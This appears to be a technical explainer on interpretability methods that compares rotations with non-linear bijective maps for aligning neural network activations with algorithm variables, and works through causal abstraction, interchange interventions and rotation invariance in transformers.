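# Bijective translations between neural representations and interpretable variables: rotations versus non-linear maps

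## Networks as causal models, and the problem of choosing variables

In research on neural networks, a bijective translation is a reversible change of variables that describes the numbers inside a network in new coordinates without losing information. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to turn trained networks back into algorithms a person can follow, use these translations because a network's original coordinates are often hard to interpret. The simplest translation in common use is a rotation. Researchers disagree about whether rotations are enough, or whether some networks store information in a form that only a non-linear map can separate. The disagreement matters because non-linear maps are flexible enough to find structure that isn't there. Both approaches need an account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm, and most of this work takes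 that account from the theory of causal models.

### A network is a causal model already

A neural network turns a list of numbers into an output through a sequence of layers, each made up of units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The list of all activations in a layer is its hidden vector, so a layer of 16 neurons has a hidden vector of 16 numbers, or a point in 16-dimensional space. A recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, has a hidden vector for each time step. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what any particular neuron will stand for.

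*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, a function that computes its value from those of other variables. A neural network already fits this definition. Its variables are its neurons, and each neuron's mechanism is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. Economists have to infer mechanisms from data, but a network's mechanisms are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can measure or alter any variable exactly. So in one sense we already know every causal fact about the network, but we lack a description of it that a human can understand and use.

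A toy network from the same paper gives the flavour. It takes two positive numbers x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden neurons and one output:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), Y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃)

When the inputs are 5 and 3, the hidden neurons take the values 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The network returns the larger of its two inputs. A patient reader can work this out by hand from four formulas, but could not work out what a network does from millions of them, even though they would be just as exact.

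### The hierarchical equality task

The most common example in this literature is a small puzzle called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and False otherwise. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have long used puzzles of this kind to test relational reasoning. For a network, the objects are vectors. In the version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), each object is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, so the network receives 16 numbers.

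One obvious algorithm is tree-shaped. It takes four objects, X₁ to X₄, and computes Y₁, which is True if X₁ equals X₂, and Y₂, which is True if X₃ equals X₄. It then outputs Z, which is True if Y₁ and Y₂ agree. This algorithm is also a causal model, with the Xs as inputs, the Ys as intermediate variables and Z as the output. Researchers call it a high-level algorithm and the network the low-level model.

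A trained network that gets every case right may not be running this algorithm, since other algorithms give the same answers. One of them stores the identity of the first object in its only intermediate variable and leaves all the comparing to the final step, yet it agrees with the tree on every possible input. Telling such algorithms apart requires examining the network's internals.

### Interventions, and swapping values between runs

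A hard intervention replaces the mechanism of a variable with a constant. For example, we can fix Y₂ to True regardless of the values of X₃ and X₄, then recompute everything downstream. This is easy to interpret in the tree algorithm but less so in a network, where it is hard to know which activations would count as "True".

Interchange interventions get around this by borrowing the constant from another run. One picks a base input and a source input, runs the model on the source, and notes the value of some intermediate variable. Then one runs the model on the base with that variable held at the noted value. Here is a case that Geiger and colleagues use, with Y₂ as the variable to swap:

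| Run | X₁, X₂ | X₃, X₄ | Y₁ | Y₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | True | False | False |
| Source | square, pentagon | triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| Base, with Y₂ from the source | pentagon, pentagon | triangle, square | True | True (swapped in) | True |

Both ordinary runs output False, and the mixed run outputs True. If a network also outputs True after the matching swap of activations, it can't have simply passed along the answer from either input.

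Swaps also distinguish between the rival algorithms. With the same base and (square, square, triangle, triangle) as the source, the effect of swapping a group of neurons that is a candidate for the intermediate variable depends on what the group encodes. If it encodes whether the first pair is equal, the swap changes nothing, because the value is True in both runs, and the output stays False. If it encodes the identity of the first object, the swap replaces the base's first pentagon with a square. Neither pair then matches, so the output should flip to True.

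One such test proves little, so researchers run many and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. On a true/false task with balanced answers, guessing yields about 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. The score also depends on which swaps the researcher samples, and it compares only final outputs.

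### Alignment and constructive abstraction

To define the matching swap precisely, we need to specify which activations in the network correspond to Y₂. An alignment does this for every variable of the algorithm by assigning it a group of network variables. (This sense of "alignment" is unrelated to giving AI systems the right goals.) The groups cannot overlap, and network variables that belong to no group are discarded. The alignment also includes a map for each group from its activations to the value of the corresponding algorithm variable.

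To show a complete alignment, Geiger and colleagues built a small network for hierarchical equality by hand. Two input neurons encode each shape; a pentagon, for instance, is the pair (0.012, −0.301). The alignment assigns the first four of the eight neurons in the first hidden layer to Y₁ and the last four to Y₂, and it discards the later hidden neurons. It assigns the two output neurons to Z, which counts as True when the neuron for True has the larger activation. To label the activations of a hidden group, one runs the network on an input, records the group's activations, and gives them the value that the algorithm computes for the same input. If two inputs produce identical activations but need different labels, the alignment fails. Only activations that some real input produces have labels, so interchange interventions are the natural test because they never put a group of neurons into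 a state without a label.

The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, under a given alignment, if interventions at the two levels always agree. In symbols, for every low-level intervention i that the alignment covers,

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i)

where τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm and ω translates interventions in the same way. One can intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm, and must arrive at the same place. This asks for more than a perfect IIA, since every aligned variable has to agree and not just the output. For the handmade network the check is finite. There are three shapes and four positions, hence 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable.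 The authors report that their code confirms the agreement.

Any alignment breaks down into three operations: discarding some variables, merging the rest into groups, and merging values that make no difference. Merging values has precedent in philosophy. Geiger and colleagues take an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck would be misleading, since the bird would also have pecked at scarlet, so the right variable is whether the target is red.

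Merging can go too far, though, as in the toy network for the larger of two numbers. If we discard Y₃, merge Y₁ with Y₂, and keep only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂, we get an algorithm that compares the two numbers and returns the larger one. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but it fails the test just described. With (5, 3) as the base and (1, 5) as the source, the source gives Y₁ = 0 and Y₂ = 4. When we put those values into the base run, where x₁ + x₂ is still 8, the network outputs ½(0 + 4 + 8) = 6. The same intervention on the algorithm sets its comparison to "the second number is larger", so it returns 3. The results differ because the network uses the size of the difference between the numbers, while the algorithm keeps only its sign. The two always agree on ordinary inputs, so testing without interventions could not have revealed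 the mismatch.

### Why single neurons make poor variables

The handmade network was easy to align because its designers kept the two comparisons in separate neurons. Training offers no such courtesy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a minimal case where alignment with neurons breaks down. The task is logical AND, with True and False coded as 1 and 0. Two hidden neurons compute

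H₁ = 0.94·x₁ − 0.34·x₂ and H₂ = 0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

and the network answers True when H₁ + H₂ exceeds 1.8. (The coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees.) It gets all four cases right. Now try to treat H₁ as the variable for the first input. Take (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source. Swapping in the first input should give True AND True, so the algorithm predicts True. In the network, H₁ moves from −0.34 to 0.60 while H₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the answer is still False. Treating H₂ as the variable for the first input is no better, since the sum then comes to 0.94. And if both neurons go into one group, that group carries both inputs at once and one can no longer swap either alone.

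*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two problems that both occur here. A neuron is polysemantic if it seems to represent several unrelated concepts, whereas a monosemantic neuron is active if and only if one particular feature is present. A representation is distributed if a single feature corresponds to a combination of neurons, from a handful to the entire layer. In the AND network, both neurons are polysemantic and both inputs have distributed representations. A distributed representation alone would not be a problem for an alignment, because a group can contain any number of neurons. The problem is that the two inputs share neurons. Groups must not overlap, so a neuron that takes part in two concepts can belong to only one concept's group.

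*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea of concepts spread over many units back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. Concepts also share neurons in present-day language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) measured how strongly individual neurons in a Llama model responded to texts about different concepts. Each neuron's activations clustered around a different level for each concept, with limited overlap between the clusters. A single neuron can thus carry several concepts at different strengths, so knowing only that it is active isn't enough to identify the concept.

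Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it made no errors, then looked in its first hidden layer for the two equality variables of the tree algorithm. They searched by brute force through groups of neighbouring neurons, and the best alignment reached an IIA of 0.60. Another neuron-by-neuron alignment, derived from a rotation they had trained, reached 0.73. The rotation itself reached 1.00. A better neuron-by-neuron alignment may exist, since the search covered only neighbouring neurons and missed the one that scored 0.73. But the gap is wide, and anyone who had tested only neuron-by-neuron alignments would have wrongly concluded that this network does not run the tree algorithm.

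For some behaviours, though, a model's own neurons are a workable place to start. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the MLP layers of language models, which are built like the simple networks above, describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks trained to re-express a hidden vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In a task that goes from a city to its state to the state's capital, small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate step, and steering them could change the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) builds on this result and cites further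 evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a newer model. However, finding that a hundred neurons control a behaviour doesn't show that each of them does only one job, and an alignment with several variables requires jobs that can be separated.

Geiger and colleagues treat the choice of whether to analyse a network by its neurons, by directions in the space of hidden vectors or by whole components as an empirical hypothesis that experiments can refute. In the AND network, the coefficients show that rotating the axes by 20 degrees gives each input its own coordinate. Nobody can read the right change of coordinates off the weights of a large trained network, so researchers have to search for it. Before aligning, they must decide whether to allow only rotations, all reversible linear maps or all reversible functions, and that choice can affect whether they conclude that the network runs a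 given algorithm.

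## What a bijective translation is and what it preserves

Rotating the axes of the AND network by 20 degrees loses no information, because the rotation can be reversed. But a causal model also has mechanisms and interventions, so changing its variables requires defining new mechanisms and translating each intervention into the new variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) gives a single construction that does both for any reversible map, linear or not.

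### The definition

Call a list of values, one for every variable of a model, a state. Let F be the function that takes a state and recomputes all the variables from it at once, using the old mechanisms. Let τ be a bijection, a map that pairs every old state with exactly one new state and leaves no new state out. The bijective translation of the model under τ is the model whose mechanisms are

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

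The formula takes a state v* in the new variables, applies the inverse map to recover the old state, runs the old mechanisms on it, and maps the output back to the new variables. The mechanism of a single new variable gives that variable's entry in the result.

A state v is a solution of the model if recomputing it changes nothing, that is, if F(v) = v. A feedforward network with a given input has exactly one solution, the activations from an ordinary run. A model with feedback can have several solutions or none. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two variables, where X is 6 if Y is True and 0 otherwise, and Y is True if X exceeds 5. Both (6, True) and (0, False) are solutions. If Y is instead True when X is 5 or less, there is no solution, because each value of Y leads to the opposite one. The definition of a translation covers these cases too, since it doesn't depend on layers or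 an order of computation.

### Two bits on tilted axes

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a variant of the AND network whose axes tilt the other way. It stores two bits, x₁ and x₂, in two hidden variables,

Y₁ = 0.94·x₁ + 0.34·x₂ and Y₂ = −0.34·x₁ + 0.94·x₂

and outputs 1 if 1.28·Y₁ + 0.60·Y₂ equals 2, and 0 otherwise. (The exact coefficients are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, then their sum and their difference.) This weighted sum, the read-out, undoes the tilt before adding, so on an ordinary run it equals x₁ + x₂ and the network computes AND without error.

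Suppose a researcher thinks Y₁ represents x₁ and tests this with an interchange intervention. The base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). The algorithm takes its first bit from the source and its second from the base. Both are 1, so it outputs 1. The table shows what the network does when the researcher swaps the raw coordinate Y₁, and when they instead rotate the axes back and swap the first coordinate.

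| Run | Y₁ | Y₂ | Read-out | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Source (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Base, raw Y₁ from the source | 1.28 | 0.94 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Base, first rotated coordinate from the source | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 1 |

Changing x₁ from 0 to 1 should add exactly 1 to the read-out. The change in Y₁ adds 1.20, and a matching change in Y₂ would normally subtract 0.20, but the raw swap leaves Y₂ unchanged. Using a threshold instead of the strict test for equality with 2 would not fix this. With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, the raw swap gives a read-out of 1.56 where the algorithm outputs 1. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, it gives 1.64 where the algorithm outputs 0. A threshold would therefore have to be both below 1.56 and above 1.64, which is impossible.

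The swap in rotated coordinates gets every case right. In the table it reproduces the whole source state only because base and source share their second bit. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, it sets the hidden variables to 0.94 and −0.34, the state for the input (1, 0), and the read-out is 1.

The translation τ rotates the two hidden variables back by 20 degrees and leaves the inputs and the output unchanged. The formula then gives the translated model the mechanisms Y₁* = x₁ and Y₂* = x₂, with an output of 1 if Y₁* + Y₂* equals 2. The AND algorithm is directly visible in these variables.

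### Interventions that reuse the old mechanism

In the new variables, the successful swap is an ordinary hard intervention, because it fixes Y₁* to a constant. In the old variables, it sets both neurons to values that depend on x₂, so it fixes neither to a constant. Geiger and colleagues call this kind of operation an interventional, a rule that takes the old mechanisms and returns new ones.

Hard and soft interventions both discard a variable's old mechanism. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant, and a soft one replaces it with another function. An interventional may instead build on the old mechanism. Suppose Y is True exactly when X exceeds 5. "Make Y True" is a hard intervention, "make Y True exactly when X is at most 5" is a soft one, and "negate whatever Y's mechanism returns" is an interventional that is neither. Negating once gives the same model as the soft intervention.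 Negating twice restores the original mechanism, while applying the soft intervention twice has the same effect as applying it once.

Every hard intervention on the new variables has a matching interventional on the old ones. If the hard intervention fixes some new variables to the values i*, the matching mechanisms in the old variables are

G(v) = τ⁻¹(O(τ(F(v))))

where O overwrites the chosen entries with i* and leaves the others as they are. In words, one runs the old mechanisms, translates the result, overwrites the chosen coordinates and translates back. For the tilted network, fixing Y₁* to a value a gives

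Y₁ = 0.94·a + 0.34·b and Y₂ = −0.34·a + 0.94·b

where b is 0.34 times the value that the old mechanism gives Y₁ plus 0.94 times the value that the old mechanism gives Y₂. That sum works out to x₂. The operation therefore replaces the first bit and keeps the second, even though both neurons carry some of each. When the value a comes from a run on a source input, Geiger and colleagues call the whole procedure a distributed interchange intervention.

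### Why every translation is exact

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when two causal models count as consistent descriptions of one system. A gas, for example, can be described by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and a physicist would like to reason about heating it using either description. Their answer is the exact transformation, which consists of a map τ between states and a map ω between interventions that satisfy the same equation as in constructive abstraction. Constructive abstraction is the special case where both maps come from an alignment. Rubenstein and colleagues allow for random noise and compare probability distributions, while Geiger and colleagues use a deterministic version, which suits neural networks.

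The map ω must meet two further conditions. Every intervention considered on the new model must correspond to at least one on the old model, and ω must preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. Rubenstein and colleagues show what goes wrong when the order isn't preserved. Let X₁ be 1, let X₂ be random, and let the new model keep only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and then setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. In the old model, the second intervention adds to the first, so both can hold at once. In the new model, setting the sum to 0 replaces the earlier setting of 1, so the two interventions can't be combined.

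Geiger and colleagues prove that every bijective translation is an exact transformation, with the matching interventionals as its interventions. The proof is short. A state v is a solution of the old model under the matching interventional if

v = τ⁻¹(O(τ(F(v))))

Apply τ to both sides, and the outermost τ⁻¹ disappears:

τ(v) = O(τ(F(v)))

By the definition of the translated mechanisms, τ(F(v)) is the same as F*(τ(v)). So

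τ(v) = O(F*(τ(v)))

This last line is the condition for τ(v) to be a solution of the new model under the hard intervention. Each step also works in reverse because τ is reversible, so every solution of the new model comes from a solution of the old one. The order condition also holds because each interventional copies the structure of the hard intervention it came from.

The proof assumes only that τ has an inverse, so it holds even if τ is non-linear or discontinuous, or if the activations are not numbers.

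### Features that one can set independently

Unrestricted interventionals are too powerful to be informative. Those that target all variables include every function from models to models with the same variables, including one that replaces the whole network with another. Geiger and colleagues therefore look for classes of interventionals that behave like hard interventions, and they find two laws that capture this similarity.

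One law is commutativity, which means that the order of two interventions doesn't matter when they set different variables. The other is left-annihilativity, which means that only the later intervention counts when both set the same variable. A set of operations with this structure is an intervention algebra. Soft interventions on single variables satisfy both laws, but interventionals need not. For example, flipping a bit breaks the second law because flipping it twice restores the original value, while the law requires the same result as flipping it once.

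Geiger and colleagues prove that the laws are enough to recover a set of variables. If basic operations are sorted into groups so that operations from different groups commute and each operation cancels earlier ones from its own group, the result has exactly the structure of hard interventions on some model. Each group becomes a variable, and each operation in it becomes a value of that variable. The proof puts any sequence of operations into a normal form by deleting every operation that a later one overrides and sorting the rest into a fixed order. Two sequences are equivalent when their normal forms match.

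Their example is the decimal digits of a whole number. To set the digit in the place worth 10ᵖ to q, one replaces the number v with

v − (the current digit in that place)·10ᵖ + q·10ᵖ

One bijective translation pairs each number from 0 to 9,999 with its four digits. Different digits can be set in either order, so setting the tens digit of 4,725 to 9 and the hundreds digit to 0 gives 4,095 whichever is set first. When the same digit is set twice, only the last value remains, so setting the tens digit of 4,725 to 9 and then to 1 gives 4,715. The digits therefore behave as separate variables, even though a model with one integer variable does not store them separately.

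No linear map could extract these features. A linear function of a sum must equal the sum of the function's values, but the tens digit of 5 is 0 and the tens digit of 5 + 5 is 1. A rotation is even more limited, because a single number lies on one axis, where the only orthogonal changes of coordinates are to leave the number alone or to flip its sign.

Geiger and colleagues define modular features as any set of variables that form an intervention algebra and are accessible through a bijective translation. They kept the definition broad so that the theory would not presuppose the linear representation hypothesis, but it still excludes some sets. In the tilted network, for example, the raw coordinate Y₁ and the first rotated coordinate cannot be modular features in the same set, because they overlap and so the order of interventions on them matters. Starting from the state (0, 0), setting the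 rotated coordinate to 1 and then Y₁ to 0 ends at (0, −0.34), while the reverse order ends at (0.94, −0.34).

Within a single translation, however, both laws hold automatically, because the matching interventionals inherit them from hard interventions on the new variables, whatever the map. If a feature is modular in this sense, one can set it without disturbing the other features in the set, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. For example, the digits of a number are modular even in a program that only doubles the number.

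### What changes under a translation

The theorem guarantees that the translation τ preserves solutions. For every intervention on the new variables, τ maps the old model's solutions under the matching interventional one-to-one onto the new model's solutions. If τ leaves the inputs and the output unchanged, as in the tilted network, the model also behaves the same on every input. But the translation can change much of what makes a model readable.

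A bijective translation doesn't always preserve the number of connections between variables. In the tilted network, each hidden variable depends on both inputs, which makes four connections. After the rotation, each depends on one input, which makes two. The inverse rotation is also a bijective translation, and it brings back the four connections. Sparseness therefore depends on the choice of variables, and so does the simplicity of a mechanism. A model that adds two whole numbers has a very short formula. Translated into digits, it needs carries, and the thousands digit of the sum can depend on the ones, tens, hundreds and thousands digits of both numbers.

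A hard intervention can also stop being one. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, give a compact case with two bits and the exclusive or, written ⊕, which is 1 when its two arguments differ. Their map is

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂)

Fixing x₁ to 0 is a simple intervention in the old variables. In the new variables, y₁ and y₂, the same intervention sets y₁ to the current value of y₂, which isn't a constant. If x₁ represented a concept, reading that concept now requires both y₁ and y₂. The change of variables therefore preserves every solution but not the assignment of concepts to separate variables.

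Zaghw and colleagues then work out which maps preserve every constructive abstraction. Suppose each concept has its own block of variables. A map preserves every constructive abstraction on those blocks exactly when it changes coordinates within each block and then at most permutes the coordinates, with the record of which coordinates belong to which concept updated to match. Any other bijection breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve the one a researcher cares about. For example, with four bits in blocks {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, adding x₃ by exclusive or to both x₁ and x₂ mixes the blocks. If the first concept is x₁ ⊕ x₂, it is still preserved because the two copies of x₃ cancel.

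The freedom inside a block matters because networks trained separately can store the same concept in different internal coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues trained a set of small autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input from a short code, on synthetic data with two known concepts. They edited one concept in a reference model, transferred the edit to the other models with maps fitted block by block, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. The normalised error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for plain reconstruction. However, only four of the ten other models reconstructed the data well enough to be included, and the models' architecture matched the way the data were made. The experiment illustrates the theorem in a favourable setting but does not show how clean the blocks in a language model are.

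### Maps that work one layer at a time

Perhaps the worst that a translation can do is to destroy the order of computation. Take a model in which A is an input with the value 3 and B copies A. Introduce the new variables U = A + B and W = B, a linear and perfectly reversible change. The definition gives the mechanisms

U = 3 + U − W and W = U − W

Each variable now depends on itself and on the other. The only solution is U = 6 and W = 3, the translation of A = 3 and B = 3, as the theorem requires. But we have to solve the two equations together instead of computing one variable after the other, which would be an odd way to describe a feedforward network.

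The trouble comes from mixing a cause with its own effect, and it cannot arise if the map treats each layer separately. Let τₖ be the map for layer k, and let Fₖ be the function by which the network computes layer k from the layer before. The translated mechanism is then

h*ₖ = τₖ(Fₖ(τₖ₋₁⁻¹(h*ₖ₋₁)))

where h*ₖ is the translated hidden vector of layer k. To find the old values of layer k − 1, one needs only the new values of layer k − 1. So the new layer k depends on the new layer k − 1 and on nothing that comes later. If a layer also reads from layers further back, as in many modern networks, the same reasoning applies to each of them. What may change is the wiring within this order, that is, which coordinate of one layer feeds which coordinate of the next.

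Most methods for finding features change a single hidden vector and leave every other variable alone. Geiger and colleagues describe several of them this way, including principal component analysis, which rotates the axes towards the directions in which activations vary most. Sparse autoencoders would be bijective translations only if they reconstructed each hidden vector perfectly. In practice they never do, so they provide an approximate translation.

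Translating one layer at a time preserves the order of the layers but doesn't limit what the map itself computes. Suppose a network passes two bits, x₁ and x₂, unchanged through a hidden layer and computes their exclusive or at the output. Applying the map of Zaghw and colleagues to the hidden layer makes its first coordinate x₁ ⊕ x₂, so the output only has to copy it. The translation is exact and respects the layers, but it places the exclusive or one layer earlier than the network computes it. This is easy to spot with two bits, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* raises it as a general concern about unrestricted maps.

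### Exactness doesn't pick the variables

Every bijection passes the test of exactness, so passing it is not evidence for any particular bijection. The tilted coordinates, the rotated coordinates and any scrambled version of either all describe the same network exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and they don't believe a single correct model exists.

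Philosophers of causation had made a similar point without reference to neural networks. Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considered what happens to causal inference when one replaces a system's variables with a different but equivalent set. His practical examples included brain imaging, where researchers merge thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and may mix regions with different functions. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extended Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of others plus noise, and argued that the failure to single out one set of variables is quite general in these models.

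Nelson Goodman invented the colour word "grue". Roughly, a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. The word looks contrived, but a speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green". The exclusive-or map has the same symmetry. The new variable y₁ looks like an artificial mixture of x₁ and x₂, but x₁ looks just as artificial when written in the new variables as y₁ ⊕ y₂.

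Eberhardt examines two ways to break the tie: the possibility of intervening and a preference for simpler systems. In a laboratory, it may be feasible to manipulate one quantity and not another, but this helps little with a neural network, where a program can overwrite a rotated coordinate, or a digit, about as easily as a neuron. Simplicity looks more promising, since the rotated AND network is simpler than the tilted one, with fewer connections and a plain sum for a read-out. But a researcher who relies on simplicity has to say whether the map's own complexity counts, because a complicated enough map can make almost any model look simple.

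### Alignments can fail

Because an alignment discards detail, the effect of an intervention may not be consistently defined, a problem that never arises with a bijective translation.

Rubenstein and colleagues give an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some studies of diets found that raising it increased the disease, while others found that raising it reduced the disease. On the now-prevailing view, total cholesterol includes LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. "Set total cholesterol to this level" is not a well-defined intervention, because its effect depends on the amounts of LDL and HDL, which the model leaves out.

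A bijective translation of the same system would have avoided the contradiction. One such translation replaces LDL and HDL with their sum and difference, which is a 45-degree rotation apart from the scale. Each diet then changes both new variables in a definite way, and the model predicts its effect correctly. The contradiction appears only when we keep the sum and drop the difference.

A model can safely drop detail that makes no difference to the variables that remain. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for certain averages. Suppose that two causes, W₁ and W₂, produce two effects, Z₁ = W₁ + 2W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁ + W₂. Each cause contributes the same total amount, 3, to the effects, so the average of the effects is three times the average of the causes, whichever cause one raises. A model with only the two averages is therefore exact. If W₁ contributed more than W₂, the effect of raising the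 average would depend on which cause one raised, as with total cholesterol. Exactness also depends on which interventions one considers. The result for averages covers interventions that set all the causes, all the effects or both, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that their examples would not remain exact for larger sets of interventions.

To interpret a network, a researcher first translates it and then aligns the new coordinates with the variables of an algorithm. Exact transformations compose, so if the alignment holds exactly for the translated network, the algorithm is also an exact transformation of the original network. The translation adds no error, so any failure comes from the alignment. In the tilted network, aligning each bit with one raw neuron fails, but aligning each bit with one rotated coordinate succeeds. An IIA score therefore measures the translation and alignment together.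 Another translation might improve a low score, and a high score is less impressive the more translations the researcher was free to try.

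## Changes of coordinates that leave a network of the same kind

A bijective translation re-describes a network without changing its weights, and the theorem on translations holds for any reversible map. A stricter requirement is to change the weights so that the network itself computes in the new coordinates, with the same architecture and the same outputs. Such a change of weights is a symmetry of the architecture. Two networks related by a symmetry are equally good solutions to the training task, so if concepts line up with single neurons in one but not the other, the architecture gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second.

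### Linear layers and ReLU layers

Consider a network with no non-linear function, which computes h = W₁x and then y = W₂h. Take any invertible matrix A, replace W₁ with AW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The hidden vector is now Ah, and the output is

W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x

which is what it was before. A can rotate, stretch or shear the hidden vector, and the neighbouring weights absorb it.

A ReLU between the two matrices breaks this. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The same rotation takes (0, −2) to (1.41, −1.41), which ReLU also turns into (1.41, 0). The original layer gives different results for these two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 0), but the rotated layer gives the same result for both, so no choice of weights in later layers can recover the difference.

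Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices A have a matrix B such that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for all x, where σ is a given activation function. For ReLU, these matrices reorder the neurons, multiply each by a positive number, or do both. Since ReLU(3x) = 3·ReLU(x), tripling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and dividing its outgoing weights by three leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The sigmoid, a smooth function with values between 0 and 1, allows only reordering. Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the matrices allowed for ReLU single out the neurons' axes, in the sense that any finite set of rays that every such matrix maps onto itself must lie along those axes.

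They tested the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs to see how much accuracy would return. A random orthogonal matrix left accuracy significantly lower after this retraining than a random reordering and rescaling did.

It is still legitimate to rotate a ReLU layer when interpreting it. The rotation that scored an IIA of 1.00 on hierarchical equality re-described the layer without changing the weights. But the mechanisms in the new coordinates are no longer plain weighted sums followed by ReLU.

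### Rotating a transformer

Rotations do better in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer keeps a hidden vector for each token, a word or piece of a word, and passes it through a series of blocks. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process each token separately. Each block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. For a vector x in the stream, one block performs the update

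x → x + W_out σ(W_in N(x))

where σ is the block's non-linear part, W_in and W_out are its reading and writing weights, and N is a normalisation. In many models N is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square, so that only its direction matters.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate the whole stream by any orthogonal matrix Q without changing the output, a property they call computational invariance. The matrix that turns tokens into vectors gets an extra Q, so the stream starts at Qx instead of x. A rotation preserves length, so N(Qx) = Q·N(x). Now replace W_in with W_inQᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the block computes

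W_inQᵀQ·N(x) = W_in N(x)

and σ receives exactly the numbers it received before. Replace W_out with QW_out, and the block adds a rotated version of its old result, so the stream holds Q times its old value again. The argument repeats for every block. At the end, an extra Qᵀ in the matrix that turns the stream into scores for the next token undoes the rotation. The non-linear functions cause no trouble because they act between W_in and W_out, in coordinates that Q never touches.

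Other matrices fail at the normalisation step. Doubling the first coordinate of (3, 4) changes its length from 5 to 7.2, while doing the same to (0, 5) changes nothing. RMSNorm would then divide by wrong amounts that vary from vector to vector, which no fixed set of weights could correct. *DOTResize* (2025), which shrinks models by merging neurons, avoids this problem by factoring an invertible matrix into an orthogonal part and a triangular part and sending only the orthogonal part through RMSNorm.

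RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each coordinate, which would also break the symmetry, so *QuaRot* (2024) folds the scales into the neighbouring weights before rotating. LayerNorm needs one more step because it subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction, the vector of all ones. But subtracting the average is linear, so Ashkboos and colleagues build it into the matrices that write to the stream. The coordinates of every vector that reaches LayerNorm then already average zero, and what remains of LayerNorm is an RMSNorm.

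Ashkboos and colleagues used rotations to make models smaller rather than to interpret them. They rotated the stream so that its leading coordinates carried most of the variation, then deleted the rest. The best rotation differed from block to block, so they had to insert an extra matrix where one block's output joins the next, which makes the architecture slightly different. After they cut Llama-2 70B by 25%, it kept 96% of its performance on standard tasks, or 99% with a little retraining. The loss comes from the deletion, since the rotation is exact.

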